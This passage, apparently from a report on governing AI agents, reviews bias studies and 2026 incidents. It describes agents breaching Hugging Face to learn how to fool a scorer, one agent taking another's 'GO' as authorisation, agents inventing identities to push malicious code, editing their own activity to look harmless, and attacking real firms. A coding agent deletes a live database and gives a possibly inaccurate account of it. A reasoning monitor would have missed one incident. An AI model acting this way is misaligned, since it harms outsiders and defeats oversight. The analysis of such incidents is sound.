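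A short experiment can reveal misplaced trust, but it cannot show the effect of months of routine. If one in 500 requests is bad and a manager sees 50 a day, a bad one arrives about every two weeks. An experiment in which every fifth request is bad keeps people far more alert. The company could better estimate how often its managers catch bad requests by occasionally adding a harmless fake that deserves rejection, such as an order to an unapproved supplier, and counting how many they catch. It should also count the good requests they reject, since a manager who refused everything would catch every fake.

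### Bias in hiring and purchasing

Human review may not remove bias either. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants selected each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The researchers controlled the AI's bias and the quality of the CVs, so they could attribute the change to the recommendations. The participants were not recruiters choosing future colleagues. Real recruiters might take more care or have less time.

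Having a person make the final decision is therefore weak evidence that an employer's hiring process is fair. The result also matters for legal rules that depend on whether a human takes a meaningful part in a decision, because these participants made a real choice and still reproduced the AI's bias.

Tests of purchasing agents have mostly studied how they choose products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. They were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed. Because positions were random, the position itself must have affected the choice, rather than the qualities of the products shown there.

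Microsoft researchers found a related bias in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A small supplier that needs an hour to prepare a quote could lose to a larger one that replies automatically, even though nobody told the agent to prefer large suppliers. Both studies used models from 2025, so newer models may not show the same biases.

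Companies can run similar tests on their own agents. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) includes a case on SAVOS, an agentic hiring tool from Impress.ai. The company could give the purchasing agent pairs of supplier profiles that differ only in the supplier's age and size, with the same prices and delivery records, and shuffle the order. If the agent still ranks the younger supplier lower, its delivery record can't be the reason.

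Detecting a small difference takes many runs. The company would need roughly 1,560 rankings of each version, under the usual statistical conventions, to detect reliably that an agent chooses young suppliers 45% of the time instead of 50%. An agent can produce these in about a day, whereas a company that places 20 orders a month would wait many years for as many real ones. But the artificial profiles leave out what the agent would find online about a real supplier and what it has stored in memory about past orders. If the bias comes from that information, the agent could pass the test and still rank small suppliers lower at work.

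## Incidents and surveys from real use

In several of the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems unrelated to the test. The organisations running the tests had kept transcripts of their agents' work, so they could later reconstruct most of what happened. The incidents in everyday use, at a gym and a software company, left much less detailed records.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

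In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program and must use a particular flaw in it to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Each agent had its own sandbox and could install software through an internal package service. OpenAI did not allow the agents to use the internet or contact each other.

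OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used the package service as a message board, reached the internet and, on 10 July, found exposed login details for Hugging Face. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

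In a separate investigation, two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many had received an impossible task by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task, but they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer never made the check they feared, so they gained nothing from the attack.

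Some of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. It treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. A few agents refused to take part, but at the height of the attack more than 90% of those active on the board joined in.

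Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used four accounts at four other public services. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

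OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the package service's outage in July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face and made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

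OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had in July might have performed worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred", and California has sued it over the break-in. The company isolated the research model, paused some training and made several lasting changes:

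- It requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Clearer rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Training now rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

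The outside investigation can't show whether these changes work, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to focus on the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and to leave out the company's safeguards and planned remedies. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

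### The UK institute's agents on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' filters against cyberattacks to be switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

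In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Other attempts included sending harmful files to real people and leaving instructions for other AI systems to find.

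The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm from the incident, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

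AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them appear to the agent to have no solution within the rules. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

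Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls OpenAI's case a containment failure and AISI's an authority failure:

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but the agents obtained it | Deliberately allowed |
| The organisation's own isolation | Broken | Held |
| Agents' permissions | The agents gained more than OpenAI gave them | Wider than the task required from the start |
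| How long it lasted | 8 to 19 July, after earlier breaches in training | 25 to 28 July |
| How it ended | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | A security alert led AISI to stop the tests within about an hour |
| Harm to outsiders | Stolen data and credentials | None found, though people had to deal with deceptive requests |
| Most relevant remedy | Stronger isolation | Narrower internet access and explicit limits |

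Limiting AISI's agents to the sites from which they needed tools would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agents never tried to leave theirs. AISI is now building such access controls and will require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and is checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

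The two kinds of failure can overlap. OpenAI's agents also used working credentials that strangers had left exposed, and better isolation at Hugging Face would not have invalidated those credentials. AISI's agents stayed inside the institute's sandbox but broke GitHub's terms of service, so they lacked the site owner's consent.

AISI had never told its agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Singapore's framework refers to an instruction, policy or procedure, so the agents arguably broke no stated rule under it. The definition of a control incident from NIST, NSA and CISA fits better because it includes implicit policies. For example, few employers have a written rule against inventing colleagues to get a document approved, but no employee could reasonably believe that this was allowed.

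### Claude models in an outside evaluator's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports on 141,006 test runs, including six in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet was in fact open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

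The six runs made up three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its systems.
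- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. In September it revised this account after finding, on closer study, that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most replays.

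Who should answer for the harm depends partly on whether the failure was operational or in the model. If the open connection was the main cause, responsibility falls mostly on whoever set up and checked the test. If the model would have attacked despite good evidence that its target was real, its developer bears more of it. Anthropic was both the developer and Irregular's customer, and it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An ordinary company that buys an agent would have to argue with its supplier over who was responsible, and would probably have less evidence than Anthropic did.

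The September review also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It has notified all the affected organisations. The two it reached first had not noticed the intrusions.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic introduced rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. OpenAI gave narrower access for its investigation. METR had not published its findings by early November.

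One of Anthropic's results raises doubts about monitoring a model's reasoning, a remedy that OpenAI relies on. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read the reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. A company that monitors reasoning should therefore also check the agent's actions, such as whether it has contacted an outside system.

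### The gym's waiting list

ABC News reported on 10 August that an Australian named Andrew had asked his personal assistant, an AI agent running on a Claude model, to book a gym class (summarised in Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym's rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. Andrew had not explicitly approved this. When he asked the agent to put the other customer back, it could not do so.

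The gym's booking software checked whether users were entitled to book a class or join a waiting list, but not whether they were entitled to remove somebody else, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. It therefore let Andrew's agent remove another customer from the waiting list. Andrew had no right to remove other customers himself, so he could not have given his agent the authority to do it.

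The customer who lost their place may still not know, because nobody appears to have contacted them. The agent told Andrew that the customer would have to rejoin at the back. The software company told ABC News that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to ABC's request for comment. Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility, and it is unclear whether the software now checks who may remove whom. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, so he was not a naive user.

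The directorate classed the case as specification gaming. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review what the agents do, especially when other people or outside services are involved. Most people would have considered booking a gym class a low-risk task. The risk came from what the gym's system let the agent do to others, which Andrew had no practical way of checking. Companies that run online services are better placed to prevent this, and the directorate told them to check their software for flaws that agents might exploit quickly and at scale.

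### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

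An agent deleted a database hosted by Railway, although nobody had asked it to. It used an access token it had found on the user's machine, which Railway accepted as valid. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. A deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately.

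PocketOS and its customers had about 30 hours of disruption. At first Crane believed he had lost three months of reservations, because the backups also seemed to have disappeared. But Railway had separate disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, which puts much of the responsibility on PocketOS. But Railway also admitted that its set-up process had not made clear which token to choose, and it now allows all deletions to be undone for 48 hours, whichever route a person or an agent uses. This protects customers even when an agent has more access than it needs and its user notices the deletion only afterwards.

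When Crane confronted the agent, it quoted a rule against guessing and said it had guessed. That account may be inaccurate, but the incident supports IMDA's preference for fixed controls over instructions. The agent also used a token it happened to find, much as the purchasing agent used a stored administrator password.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

AISI and Anthropic both published the total number of runs they reviewed, so it is possible to calculate a rate for their tests. For the UK institute's tests, the share of runs with unsanctioned actions is

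10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2%

For Anthropic's first review, the share of runs that broke into real systems is

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%

The first figure is almost 2,000 times the second, but the methods behind them differ too much to compare how dangerous the agents were. AISI gave every agent internet access and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, out of all runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and its first search missed some relevant transcripts. Neither figure predicts how often an office agent would overstep, since all these agents had instructions to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards. Ordinary work has no agreed unit to count. A purchasing agent's task might count as one run, ten tool calls or a single order.

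Dramatic incidents are also more likely to become public than a wrong payment that a company quietly corrects, and some victims never find out. Anthropic found its incidents only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look, and it could look because it had kept the transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* concluded that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's disclosure a few days later strengthens the case for a pattern in cybersecurity testing but provides little evidence about office work.

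Collections of incidents have the same problem. Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases show that such damage is not limited to a few famous incidents, but without a total number of agents or actions, they don't show whether it is becoming more common relative to use.

Entries in the OECD's public incident database can misstate the harm an incident caused. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, although Railway recovered the data. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes a cancelled reservation, when in fact another customer lost a place on a waiting list. Both entries label their summaries as AI-generated. The original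 accounts should be read before the entries are used to compare the severity of incidents.

None of these incidents concerns bias. Bias often shows only across many decisions, so the lack of well-known cases is poor evidence that agents treat people and businesses fairly.

### What developers disclose and how people supervise

Developers publish little about the safety of their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had an agent-specific system card, a document describing capabilities and risks. The index records what developers disclose, so a company with a blank entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private, and a buyer would have to ask to find out.

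Usage data show how people supervise agents in practice. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and of agents that customers had built on its models:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which new users let every action run without approval | About 20% |
| The same for very experienced users | Over 40% |
| Turns that new users interrupted | About 5% |
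| Turns that experienced users interrupted | About 9% |
| Customers' agent actions that appeared to have a human involved in some way | 73% |
| Customers' agent actions that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

The first four rows concern Claude Code, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's messages. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. One explanation is that they have learned to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, rather than simply trusting it. But the data can't show whether they interrupt the right actions. Watching also works better for code, which a programmer can usually restore, than for payments or emails.

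Even at 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. Anthropic used a model to classify the actions and couldn't see every safeguard its customers had added. The figures cover one developer's products in early 2026 or before, and people may supervise newer and more capable agents differently.

Evidence on inventories and owners is weaker still, because much of it comes from companies that sell products to fix the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in late 2025 for Strata Identity, an identity software vendor. Only about a fifth said that their organisation kept a real-time inventory of its agents, and just over a quarter said they could trace an agent's actions to a responsible human in all their systems. In a survey published in 2025 by SailPoint, another identity software vendor, 80% of companies reported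 that their agents had taken unintended actions. That figure covers more than unauthorised access to systems, which only 39% reported.

These respondents can report only the unauthorised actions they know about, so a company with good logs may report more of them than a company without an inventory. "Inventory" can also mean anything from a live registry to an outdated spreadsheet. A better survey would ask each organisation to pick ten agents at random from its network records, and then check how many appear in the inventory, how many have a named owner, and whether that person knows they are the owner and can switch the agent off.
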